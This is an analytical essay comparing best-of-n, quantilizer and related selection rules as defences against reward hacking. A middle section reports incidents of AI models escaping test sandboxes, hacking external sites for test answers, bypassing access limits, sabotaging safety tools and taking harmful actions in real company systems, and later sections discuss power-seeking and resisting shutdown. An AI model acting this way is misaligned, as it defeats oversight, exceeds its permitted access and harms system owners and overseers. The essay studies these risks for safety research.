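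The main weakness is that reward models make many of the same errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant with a group of five reward models, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. When a model was trained to write better summaries, its summaries doubled in length. The reward models agreed in scoring these changes as improvements, so disagreement between their scores didn't reveal the problem. Groups of reward models tend to be overconfident about answers far from their training data, which are the answers that strong optimization finds. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same problem in a model trained on GSM8K, whose score from a group of evaluators kept rising while its accuracy fell.

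Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates confident-sounding answers by 0.2, their scores are the same as accurate judges would give if those answers really were 0.2 better. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a checked solution. In one of their tests, four judges provided about as much independent information as 1.5 judges would.

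They also compared ways of combining five judges' scores on 120 GSM8K problems, with 32 answers to each problem from a very small model. The plain average selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Taking the lowest score and penalizing disagreement between the judges each reached 10.8%, which is one more problem.

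## What each rule prevents and what it costs

The worked example allows an exact comparison, because every rule faces the same exploits in the top 2% of scores. Let p(u) be the density with which a rule returns the answer at percentile u. An answer's true reward is u below the 98th percentile and zero above it, so a rule's average true reward is the integral of u × p(u) from 0 to 0.98. At each rule's best setting, this gives:

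- random pick from the top fifth: 5 × ∫ u du from 0.8 to 0.98 = 5 × (0.98² − 0.8²)/2 = 0.801
- linear weights, from a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.056: ∫ u × (u − 0.6653)/0.056 du from 0.6653 to 0.98 = 0.774
- best-of-7: ∫ u × 7u⁶ du from 0 to 0.98 = 7/8 × 0.98⁸ = 0.744
- Best-of-Poisson with μ = 6.3: ∫ u × (6.3u + 1) × exp(6.3(u − 1)) du from 0 to 0.98 = 0.732
- exponential weights with T = 0.13: ∫ u × exp((u − 1)/0.13)/0.13 du from 0 to 0.98 ≈ 0.729

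The figures for the top fifth and for the linear and exponential weights assume a very large pool. But the top-quantile rule beats best-of-7 even with a pool of only ten answers, where picking at random from the best two scores 0.765.

| Rule | Density at the very top | Average percentile | Chance of an exploit | True reward | True reward if the exploits move to the 80th–82nd percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
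| Top fifth | 5.0 | 0.900 | 10.0% | 0.801 | 0.819 |
| Linear weights | 6.0 | 0.888 | 11.6% | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| Best-of-7 | 7.0 | 0.875 | 13.2% | 0.744 | 0.843 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 7.3 | 0.866 | 13.6% | 0.732 | 0.837 |
| Exponential weights | 7.7 | 0.870 | 14.3% | 0.729 | 0.842 |

The flat pick comes first because the exploits are at the very top, where its density is lower than the other rules'. In the last column, the settings stay the same but the exploits lie between the 80th and 82nd percentiles, and everything above them is sound. The flat pick drops from first to last because it still makes each exploit five times as likely, while the other rules make them less than three times as likely. A developer who knew the exploits had moved would select harder, since best-of-100 would then earn 0.99.

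### The capability that caution gives up

If the score is perfect and only 1% of answers are right, best-of-100 succeeds 63% of the time, which is the chance that its pool contains a right answer. A random pick from the top fifth of the same pool succeeds 5% of the time, because on average only one of those 20 answers is right. The rule therefore gives up 58 percentage points of capability, meaning the true reward it loses compared with best-of-n on the same pool when the score is right.

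The cap causes this loss because it limits rare successes as much as rare disasters. With a cap of M = 5 and a 1% base rate, the chance of success stays at 5% whether the pool holds a hundred answers or a million. A developer who knew the score was perfect could set M to 100, but a cap chosen to keep out exploits will usually be much lower.

The rules that use raw scores behave quite differently here. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, with the other settings from the worked example unchanged, best-of-7 succeeds 7% of the time. In a very large pool, linear weights succeed 19% of the time and exponential weights 96%, because at T = 0.13 a right answer is about 2,200 times as likely to be selected as a wrong one. With a pool of 100, soft best-of-n succeeds 61% of the time, two percentage points less than ordinary best-of-100. But if the 1% of answers that score 1 were exploits, soft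 best-of-n would return them just as often.

This loss matters most for tasks with a reliable checker. With a perfect checker, the chance that n answers include a correct one is about 1 − exp(−np), where p is the chance that a single answer is right. At p = 1%, every 69 additional answers halve the chance of failure, and 500 answers include a correct one more than 99% of the time. Yano and colleagues prove that the failure rate can fall much more slowly with an imperfect score. With normally distributed scores, it falls roughly as a power of n rather than exponentially, even when correct answers dominate the highest scores.

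Softening selection makes little sense where a trustworthy check is available. In the robot experiments of Khattar and colleagues, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 with an error-free simulator cut the share of episodes with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the three flawed simulators, the same increase cut it only to 9.1% on average. On one task, placing a frying pan, the robot always succeeded with the error-free simulator and almost never did when the simulator had objects in the wrong positions, though each figure comes from ten episodes.

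### Is best-of-n good enough?

Two papers reach different conclusions about whether best-of-n needs replacing. Their results are compatible because they measure regret differently. Huang and colleagues measure it in average true reward and assume that the score has a small mean squared error. They find that best-of-n falls short of the best possible guarantee, even at a well-chosen n. Sriraman and Block find that best-of-n is close to optimal when regret is measured in win rate, and they assume only that the score ranks most random pairs of answers correctly.

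Their Theorem 3 bounds the win-rate regret of best-of-n against any comparison policy. Let ε be the average error in ranking random pairs. The proof has four steps:

1. Replace the comparison policy with the closest policy that makes no answer more than M times as likely. This costs at most the probability that the original policy places above that cap.
2. Judge the capped policy by the proxy score instead of the true reward, which costs at most M × ε.
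3. Compare it with best-of-n, still by the proxy score. No other way of choosing from the same n answers gets a higher proxy win rate, so best-of-n can lose only because n answers may be too few to imitate the capped policy. This costs at most ½ × exp(−n/M).
4. Return to the true reward, which costs at most n × ε, because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely.

The total is

regret ≤ excess above M + (M + n) × ε + ½ × exp(−n/M).

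Suppose the comparison policy never exceeds a ratio of M = 10 and ε is 0.1%. The bound for best-of-n is then lowest at n = 39, where it is about 6 percentage points. By the same reasoning, the bound for a random pick from the top tenth is about 3 points with 39 answers and 2 points with a very large pool. Best-of-n has a higher bound because n must be several times M before it reliably finds what the capped policy would return, and every extra draw increases the bound's last term.

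Theorem 4 shows that for any selection method, there is a task on which its regret is at least a constant times the smallest possible value of M × ε plus the excess above M. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. The task in the proof has a small set of excellent answers that the reward model underrates. The comparison policy returns them often, but the method has no way to find them. The task contains no exploits. The worst task can differ between methods, so the theorem doesn't rule out a method that beats best-of-n on a developer's actual tasks.

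### A case against the chi-squared rule

Proposition 2 shows the stronger result that the chi-squared rule can do arbitrarily worse than top-quantile selection on win rate, even when both use their best settings. The proof uses a model with only three possible answers. Here is a version with concrete numbers.

| Answer | Probability | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |
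| Good | 9.9% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |

The score ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, but the gaps between scores are misleading, because the exploit scores ten times as high as the good answer. The next table shows the results for each rule at its best setting, with a very large pool for every rule except best-of-n.

| Rule | Chance of the exploit | Win rate | Average true reward |
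|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick from the top tenth | 1.0% | 94.1% | 0.990 |
| Best-of-38 | 3.7% | 90.6% | 0.954 |
| Linear weights (chi-squared) | 9.2% | 86.3% | 0.908 |
| Exponential weights | 1.1% | 50.7% | 0.555 |
| Linear weights, with percentiles as scores | 1.1% | 94.0% | 0.989 |

Linear weights depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so they favour the exploit much more than the flat pick does. Exponential weights do even worse, because a temperature low enough to separate the good answer from the ordinary ones would give almost all the weight to the exploit. The best temperature is therefore so high that the rule barely selects at all.

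This objection to the chi-squared rule is weaker than it first appears. The rule also does worse on average true reward here, so the problem isn't specific to win rates. It arises because the scores are far from the true rewards, with a mean squared error of about 0.31. At that error, Huang and colleagues' bound on regret exceeds 1, so it gives no useful guarantee. A simple fix, shown in the last row, is to replace each score with its percentile. This shrinks the exploit's advantage over the good answer, and the chi-squared rule then does almost as well as the flat pick. The example is a good reason not to use raw scores when only their order is trustworthy.

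### Which yardstick fits

When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures always agree on which rule is better, because a rule that is right with probability a has a win rate of ½ + (a − p)/2, where p is the probability that a random answer is right. The measures also give the same ranking of the five rules in the worked example, where win rates range from 82% for the top fifth down to 75% for exponential weights.

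Win rates suit essays, advice and conversation. People can say which of two poems they prefer, but they can't measure by how much, and developers train reward models on such comparisons. Sriraman and Block add that doubling every score changes the mean squared error without changing which answer best-of-n returns. Ranking error has the opposite problem. When many answers are almost equally good, tiny errors in their scores can scramble their order and make the ranking error large, even though the differences hardly matter.

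Win rates can be misleading when disasters are rare, because they count every loss equally. An answer that deletes a company's records counts the same as one that loses because of a clumsy sentence. Suppose the true rewards of ordinary answers range evenly from 0 to 1, but one answer in 10,000 does damage worth −1,000 and gets the highest proxy score. Best-of-64 returns a disaster 0.64% of the time. It still beats a random answer in 97.8% of comparisons, less than one percentage point below its win rate without the disasters. But its average true reward is −5.4, compared with 0.40 for the unaided model.

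This also explains much of the disagreement between the theorists. Sriraman and Block point out that the earlier lower bounds for expected reward depend on rare answers with very large errors, which hardly affect win rates. They concede, and prove in Proposition 3, that a small ranking error doesn't limit the loss in expected reward. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof guarantees a loss of only a fraction ε × M of the best achievable reward, and makes that loss arbitrarily large by changing the units. The disaster example doesn't depend on changing the units.

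Expected reward also has a practical weakness, because someone has to measure it. In the disaster example, a sample of 1,000 labelled answers has a 90% chance of containing no disaster, in which case a developer would conclude that best-of-64 is excellent. A density cap limits the risk without that measurement. A random pick from the top fifth returns a disaster at most 0.05% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.40, no better than without selection, but it wins 90% of comparisons.

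A third option is to report harm separately from task completion, which can hide it. On one of Khattar and colleagues' tasks, placing a banana, the robot finished in every episode, but safety violations rose from 40% of episodes with five candidates to 80% with 50. The task had only ten episodes per setting, and the researchers picked it because it showed the effect. They also tried discarding every action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, but such a filter removes only the dangers that the simulator can predict. With noise in the object positions, the number of decisions that still led to an unsafe action rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75.

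### Head-to-head tests from 2026

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) make the widest comparison of these rules in *Best-of-Tails*. They tested best-of-n, soft best-of-n and the chi-squared rule on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU with three language models, and on the general instructions of AlpacaFarm with a fourth. Four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters scored the answers in pools of up to 1,024. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically improved at first and then declined as the pool grew. The chi-squared rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early.

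The early plateau may come partly from how *Best-of-Tails* writes the rule. Huang and colleagues give no weight to answers below a cut-off score, whereas the *Best-of-Tails* formula has no cut-off and makes the weights proportional to the score. In the worked example, selection with such weights achieves at most 0.627, compared with 0.774 for the version with a cut-off. If the experiments used this formula, they understate what the chi-squared rule can do.

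Hsu and colleagues propose a compromise that adapts to each prompt. It estimates how closely the highest scores in the pool cluster near the maximum. It then uses nearly linear weights when many answers score close to the maximum, and nearly exponential weights when high scores are rare. In their tests, this reached higher true rewards than the chi-squared rule without the later decline. The supporting theory is less convincing because it compares linear and exponential weights at the same penalty strength, which doesn't give both the same strength of selection. They also warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 answers.

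Other evidence suggests that the shape of the scores is a poor warning sign. Gui and colleagues tried to predict which of their 65 pairings of reward model and task would benefit from a limit on n. They measured each predictor by the chance that it ranks a pairing that benefits above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. A check of labelled answers near the top of the ranking reached 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.97. The spread of the highest scores, which needs no labels, reached only 0.36. Hsu and colleagues use a different statistic, but it also relies on the scores alone.

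The same study compared two ways of weakening selection on identical pools of 32 answers. The first used labelled answers to limit n where the top-ranked answers looked bad. The second was a rank-based version of soft best-of-n. Compared with best-of-32, the two methods raised correctness by an average of 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points respectively over all 65 pairings. In the six pairings where the top scorers were worse than average, each method gained about 9 points. Whether a pairing needed weaker selection therefore mattered much more than which of the two methods was used. Gui and colleagues could not include the chi-squared rule or *Best-of-Tails*, because the public data lacked the score scales and answer probabilities those methods need.

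Two further tests compare weaker selection with a better score. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, plain best-of-n peaked at 79.3% on GSM8K, and adding a penalty for unfamiliar answers to the score raised the peak to 82.6%. On the two tasks that the penalty's training data did not cover, the peak rose by about one point. These figures compare each method at its own best n, so drawing fewer answers can't explain the difference. Khattar and colleagues refitted the weights on safety and progress in the robot's score. On one group of tasks, this gave 43 safe completions out of 50, compared with 34 for soft selection with the original weights. Across 57 tasks not used for fitting, the gain was under two points with one kind of simulator error, and the results got worse with another.

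### Settings, requirements and evidence

No published test compares all of these rules at their best settings on the same pools, and none of the language-model tests above includes top-quantile selection. The last column of the table therefore uses results from separate experiments. In the guarantees column, "ratio" means the largest factor by which a rule can raise any answer's probability.

| Rule | Settings to tune | Information needed | Computation | Guarantee | Best evidence |
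|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with a hedged n | n | True rewards for a sample that includes top scorers | n answers | Ratio at most n; near-optimal win rate if n is right | GSM8K accuracy of 79% at the best n, against 72% at n = 512 |
| Top-quantile selection | Fraction 1/M | An estimate of the average error or harm on ordinary answers | Preferably many times M answers | Ratio at most M for any pool size | Mixed results in three simulated environments; no language-model test |
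| Soft best-of-n | T and n | The scale of the scores, and true rewards to choose T | n answers, with far more needed as T falls | KL divergence no higher than that of exponential weights; ratio at most n | About four points more safe completions than best-of-75 with two of three simulator errors; slightly worse on mathematics |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ | Same as for best-of-n | μ + 1 answers on average | Ratio at most μ + 1 | About the same as best-of-n |
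| Score plus similarity | β and a similarity measure | Trusted scores on a few prompts | n answers, plus comparisons between them | Ratio at most n | Clear gains with very poor reward models, almost none with better ones |
| Chi-squared rule | β | The mean squared error on ordinary answers | Several times the score range divided by β | Expected true reward within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee | Ahead of best-of-n at full budget in 20 of 22 tests with smaller reward models, behind in 14 of 22 with larger ones |
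| Penalty for unfamiliar answers | Penalty weight and n | Unlabelled answers to train the predictor, and true rewards to choose the weight | n answers, with about twice the scoring cost | Ratio at most n | GSM8K peak of 83%, against 79% for the score alone |

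## What the safety argument for mild selection assumes

The safety argument for mild selection assumes that a model's unselected answers rarely do serious harm. A rule with a density cap of M makes any harmful answer at most M times as likely as it would be without selection. For a random pick from the top fifth of answers, M is 5, so if one unselected answer in a million causes a disaster, at most five in a million will after selection. A developer might accept that increase in exchange for better answers.

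The multiplication follows from the definition of the rule, so critics have little to say against it. The conclusion also needs four premises:

1. The reference distribution is safe to begin with.
2. The harm is of a kind that the bound covers.
3. The system selects once, or its separate choices cannot combine into a larger harm.
4. The developer keeps the setting mild even though stronger selection pays.

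### Is unselected behaviour safe?

Taylor's quantilizer was meant to sample from a distribution of actions something like those a person would take, and MIRI cautioned that the method depends strongly on how designers specify that distribution. For a language model, the reference distribution is the trained model's own outputs. Developers have usually already trained the model by reinforcement learning to score well, so even its "unselected" answers reflect a great deal of earlier selection. If that training taught the model to fool graders, mild selection would be choosing from answers that already tend to fool them.

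Recent models have done this and worse. According to Willison (2026), an OpenAI model broke out of a sealed test environment in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test it was taking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude models reached data that a website had restricted to paying or authorized users, or used link shorteners to get around their browsing tool's limits. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* covers a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on real coding environments began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to.

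In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had entered real companies' systems during security exercises that the models had been told were simulated. It then recreated the most serious incident in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models in roughly 30%. At those rates, a cap of 5 gives no guarantee, because five times even the lower rate is more than 100%.

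The reply is that such situations are rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents, which involved seven runs. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to carry out a cyberattack. Seven runs in 481 million is a rate of one in 69 million, but the rate is one in 1.3 million among the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. Six of the 141,006 security evaluation runs that Anthropic checked first were involved, a rate of one in 23,500. The base rate that a developer multiplies by five therefore depends on which situations the developer counts.

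Selection also makes little difference here when we average over situations. Suppose one prompt in a million puts a model in a position where it does harm 80% of the time. Without selection, it does harm on 0.8 prompts per million. Because the model already does harm on most of these prompts, selection of any strength can raise that rate only slightly, to at most one per million. Weak selection therefore adds little danger in this case, but it doesn't reduce the danger that already exists.

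Selection matters when the model occasionally misbehaves on ordinary prompts and the reward model gives the misbehavior high scores. If 3% of a model's programs cheat on their tests and those programs all score in the top fifth, a random pick from that fifth will be a cheating program 15% of the time.

### Starting from an imitation of people

A developer could start from a safer distribution, such as a model trained only to imitate trusted people. But *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why a system can stay close to such a model without staying close to the people it imitates.

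Suppose the people would never take a certain action, but the imitator has not seen enough of their behaviour to be sure and gives it a probability of 1%. The imitation is still excellent by the usual measure, the KL divergence of the people's behaviour from the imitator's, which is only 0.01. Yet a rule with a cap of 5 can take the action 5% of the time, even though five times the people's own rate is zero.

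The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computer program that could be producing the people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts the people well, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and maximizes reward from then on. Data gathered before the event cannot distinguish the two. If the second program is Δ bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. After the event, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least about 2^−Δ to reward-maximizing behaviour, however many demonstrations it has seen.

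The result weakens the case for a loose KL penalty more than the case for a tight cap. With Δ = 20, the maximizing policy has a probability of about one in a million. A KL limit of 20 bits would let an agent follow that policy all the time, while a cap of 5 on the agent's entire future behaviour would keep the policy's probability to about five in a million. A cap of 5 on each separate action doesn't give this protection, because over nine actions the caps multiply to nearly two million.

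Real language models are not ideal imitators of this kind. Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by training an agent with a KL penalty towards Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral did not assign very low probability to simple behaviours, and the agent exploited this. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but could not test this because no practical version exists yet.

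Some newer methods also assume that the baseline is safe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) subtracts λ times an overseer's penalty from each action's utility and compares the result with a baseline action. Let B be the largest amount by which any action's utility exceeds the baseline's, and κ the smallest penalty on any harmful action. With λ = B/κ, no harmful action can score higher than the baseline. The proof assumes that the baseline never causes any loss.

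### Which harms the bound covers

Multiplying the probability of a harm by five is tolerable only if the harm is rare, and some harms are common in unselected answers. Suppose 30% of a medical assistant's answers to a worrying question tell the user to see a doctor at once, and the reward model gives these answers lower scores because they sound alarming. Top-quantile selection may then remove the warning entirely. If a missing warning counts as the harm, its base rate is 70%, so the bound is 350% and doesn't rule this out.

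The bound also fails when ordinary actions have large good and bad side effects that nearly cancel on average, because selection can keep the bad effects without the good ones that offset them. MIRI mentions this as one setting where quantilizers do badly.

Which of Carey's guarantees applies depends on how large the hidden gains and losses can be. For example, suppose the proxy score is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the demonstrators lose at most 0.02 on average through effects the score leaves out. The table gives the average true reward each strategy can guarantee.

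| Possible hidden effects of an action | Take the top scorer | Pick from the top fifth | Imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of any size, no gains | No guarantee | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Gains of any size, losses up to 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Gains of any size, losses up to 1 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.48 |
| Gains and losses of any size | No guarantee | No guarantee | 0.48 |

Quantilization has the best guarantee only in the first row. In the second row, the possible losses are small enough to ignore, so the designer may as well take the top-scoring option.

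An agent acting freely in the world probably belongs in the last row, because its actions have consequences that no score captures. A narrow task can come closer to the first row if it meets three conditions. Imitating people must already be nearly good enough, so that a modest improvement is worth having. Everything important must appear either in the score or in how people normally do the task. The selection must also not make rare, unrecorded benefits rarer. Writing a small program that runs in isolation might meet these conditions, but running a company would not.

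MIRI describes a variation, which Taylor calls targeted impact, meant to widen the range of suitable tasks. The designer specifies a restricted domain where the agent must have little effect and allows large effects elsewhere. This helps only if the designer can predict where the dangerous effects would be.

### Many choices instead of one

A popular chatbot makes millions of choices. If one unselected answer in a million causes a disaster, 100,000 answers have about a 10% chance of causing at least one. With a cap of M = 5, the chance can rise to 39%. The guarantee still works as intended, because the expected number of disasters rises at most fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5. The developer only needs to consider the total number of answers when setting M.

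Selection is more dangerous when choices build on one another, as when a system selects an answer part by part, because the ratios multiply. With a cap of 5, ten choices in a row allow a combined ratio of 5¹⁰, or almost ten million. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps, each of which the reference distribution takes 20% of the time. Without selection, the agent completes the sequence about once in ten million attempts. If the score ranks each of those steps highest, an agent that picks from the top fifth each time completes the sequence on every attempt, even though the ratio at each step stays within the cap.

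Steps that look harmless one by one may also be harmful together. For example, a trading agent might decide each minute whether to buy or sell one share, while a computer records each decision as a 0 or a 1 and runs the record as a program after a million minutes. If the reference distribution buys and sells equally often, no decision can become more than twice as likely, but the agent could still spell out a malicious program.

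The obvious remedy is to apply the cap to the whole sequence, but this reduces performance. Suppose an agent makes ten independent choices and its score is the average of their percentiles.

| Rule | Largest ratio for the whole sequence | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth at every step | about 9.8 million | 0.90 |
| An equal share of the cap at every step | 5 | 0.57 |
| Top fifth of complete sequences | 5 | 0.63 |
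| No selection | 1 | 0.50 |

Keeping the original guarantee means giving up more than two thirds of the improvement, and the loss grows with the number of steps. Choosing among complete sequences is better than dividing the cap between the steps, but it requires the agent to predict how each sequence will turn out before acting.

An extension of quantilization avoids part of this cost by assuming that harm comes from being in bad states, with no extra harm from the order in which the agent visits them. It requires a finite set of states and a known model of how actions lead from one to another. Let Z(s) be the share of its time that a policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let Z_ref(s) be the same for a trusted reference policy. Each state has an unknown penalty, and the designer knows only that the reference policy's average penalty is at most 1. In the worst case,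 the entire penalty falls on the state where Z/Z_ref is largest, and the policy's average penalty then equals that ratio. The policy with the best guarantee therefore maximizes

(average reward per step) − η × (the largest value of Z(s)/Z_ref(s)),

where η is the weight given to the hidden penalty.

This limits how much more time the agent spends in any state than the reference policy does, and the limit does not compound from step to step. Linear programming can find the policy in time polynomial in the number of states. With geometric discounting, the policy needs to depend only on the current state, as an ordinary optimal policy does. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random.

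The trading example shows where the assumption fails. If a state records only the latest trade, the agent can spell out its program without spending more than twice the usual time in any state. If a state records every trade so far, the rule detects the problem, because the reference policy almost never produces that particular record. But recording every trade creates more than 2^1,000,000 states, far too many for any computer, so the designer has to know which parts of the history matter.

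### Will the setting stay mild?

The benefits of stronger selection appear at once, while the harms may take a long time to show. Suppose a developer doubles M from 5 to 10 for a service where one unselected answer in a million causes a disaster. Over the next 10,000 answers, the chance of seeing no disaster falls from about 95% to about 90%. The developer will probably see better scores and no incidents, and may conclude that the old limit was too cautious. The same reasoning will support the next increase. A competitor with no limit adds to the pressure to raise M, especially on tasks where the reward model is accurate and the limit reduces quality the most.

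Setting M by a formula helps somewhat, because a developer who derives it from a measured error rate has to explain any increase. A developer who picked 5 because it felt safe can just as easily pick 10. An outside auditor could also check M, since it is a single number.

Selection can become stronger even if M never changes. Developers often train new models on the best outputs of old ones. If a new model reproduces the selected answers exactly, a pick from its top fifth is a pick from the top 4% of the original distribution. In the worked example with exploits in the top 2%, the first round returns an exploit 10% of the time, the second 50% and the third always. The average true reward falls from 0.80 to 0.49 to zero, even though each round on its own stays within a cap of 5. The safety argument therefore requires measuring the density ratio against a fixed reference distribution.

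### Is a quantilizer just a small optimizer?

One objection is that a quantilizer is equivalent to an ordinary optimizer with a short output. The claim is that picking at random from the top fraction q does about as well, for any goal, as taking the best strategy that fits in log₂(1/q) bits. The argument runs in both directions:

- There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ strategies of at most n bits. The best of them makes up at least a fraction 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ of the total, so a quantilizer that selects that narrowly from a uniform distribution over them does equally well.
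- A pseudo-random generator can list strategies as if drawn from the base distribution. One from the top 1/2ⁿ should turn up within a small multiple of 2ⁿ entries. Naming its place in the list takes about n bits plus a constant, so an optimizer with that many bits does at least as well as the quantilizer.

Safety researchers generally doubt that limiting a powerful optimizer to a short output makes it safe, since a harmful program can fit in a few hundred characters. If a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimizer limited in this way, the same doubt applies to quantilizers.

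The equivalence is much looser than it sounds, because it concerns only how well each design achieves its goal, and two agents can do equally well while causing very different amounts of harm. It also ignores constants, which matter a great deal. An extra 100 bits to describe the generator corresponds to dividing q by about 10³⁰. Picking from the top fifth corresponds to only 2.3 bits, which is enough to choose the best of five typical plans, as best-of-5 does. That choice is dangerous only if at least one of the five plans is dangerous.

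The objection is strong when q is tiny or when the base distribution favours anything with a short description. Any one harmful program has a probability of about one in a billion under a uniform distribution over 30-bit programs. Its probability may be far lower under a distribution over what an office worker might do on a given day. Cohen and colleagues' ideal imitator falls between these two cases, because in new situations it gives real weight to short programs that no person would follow.

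### Power-seeking under mild selection

Another worry about advanced agents is that they may seek power, such as more resources or protection from being switched off, because it makes most goals easier to achieve. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that this tendency can persist in quantilizers, despite their mild selection.

Their example is the video game Pac-Man. A ghost kills the character if it goes left, but if it goes right, it survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Assigning the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in every possible order gives six utility functions. A maximizer prefers one of the fruits under four of them and death under two, so survival is the better choice under most goals simply because it leaves more options open.

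A quantilizer that gives the three outcomes equal base probability behaves similarly. With q at one half, it returns the best outcome two thirds of the time and the second best one third of the time, so it is more likely to survive than to die under the same four utility functions. With q at two thirds, survival is more likely than death under two of them and equally likely under the rest.

The general theorem compares two sets of outcomes, the larger of which contains n copies of the smaller. Whatever utilities the designer chooses, at least n times as many ways of rearranging them among the outcomes favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for quantilizers, softmax lotteries, the best of k random draws, satisficers and even agents that minimize utility. More generally, it holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options.

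For quantilizers, the proof assumes a uniform base distribution, under which the character already survives two thirds of the time without any selection. Quantilizers are meant to use a distribution that is far from uniform. Suppose the base distribution gives death a 98% probability and each fruit 1%. A quantilizer that picks from the top fifth then reaches each fruit at most 5% of the time, so the character survives at most 10% of the time under every utility function. The theorem does not apply to such a rule because the rule depends on base probabilities as well as utilities.

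The theorem does refute the idea that randomness or modest ambition is enough to make an agent safe. An agent that wants only a limited number of paperclips may still have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. A base distribution in which people almost never do such things could stop it, so the safety argument again depends on the first premise. Turner and Tadepalli also say their results do not prove that anyone will build power-seeking agents. The results count goals but do not show which ones training will produce, and they matter less if an agent's goals match people's interests.

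### Whether anyone uses these rules for safety

No developer appears to have announced using top-quantile selection, or any other softened rule, as a safety measure. Best-of-n is common, but developers use it to improve answers. According to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

The widely used method most similar to mild selection is the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were trained with such a penalty. The penalty also helps keep training stable, so its use is only weak evidence that developers rely on mild optimization for safety.

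Developers have responded to recent incidents in other ways. After its models entered real systems, Anthropic added monitoring, tightened security in its test environments and set requirements for outside testers. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company also cut off live web access during internal evaluations.
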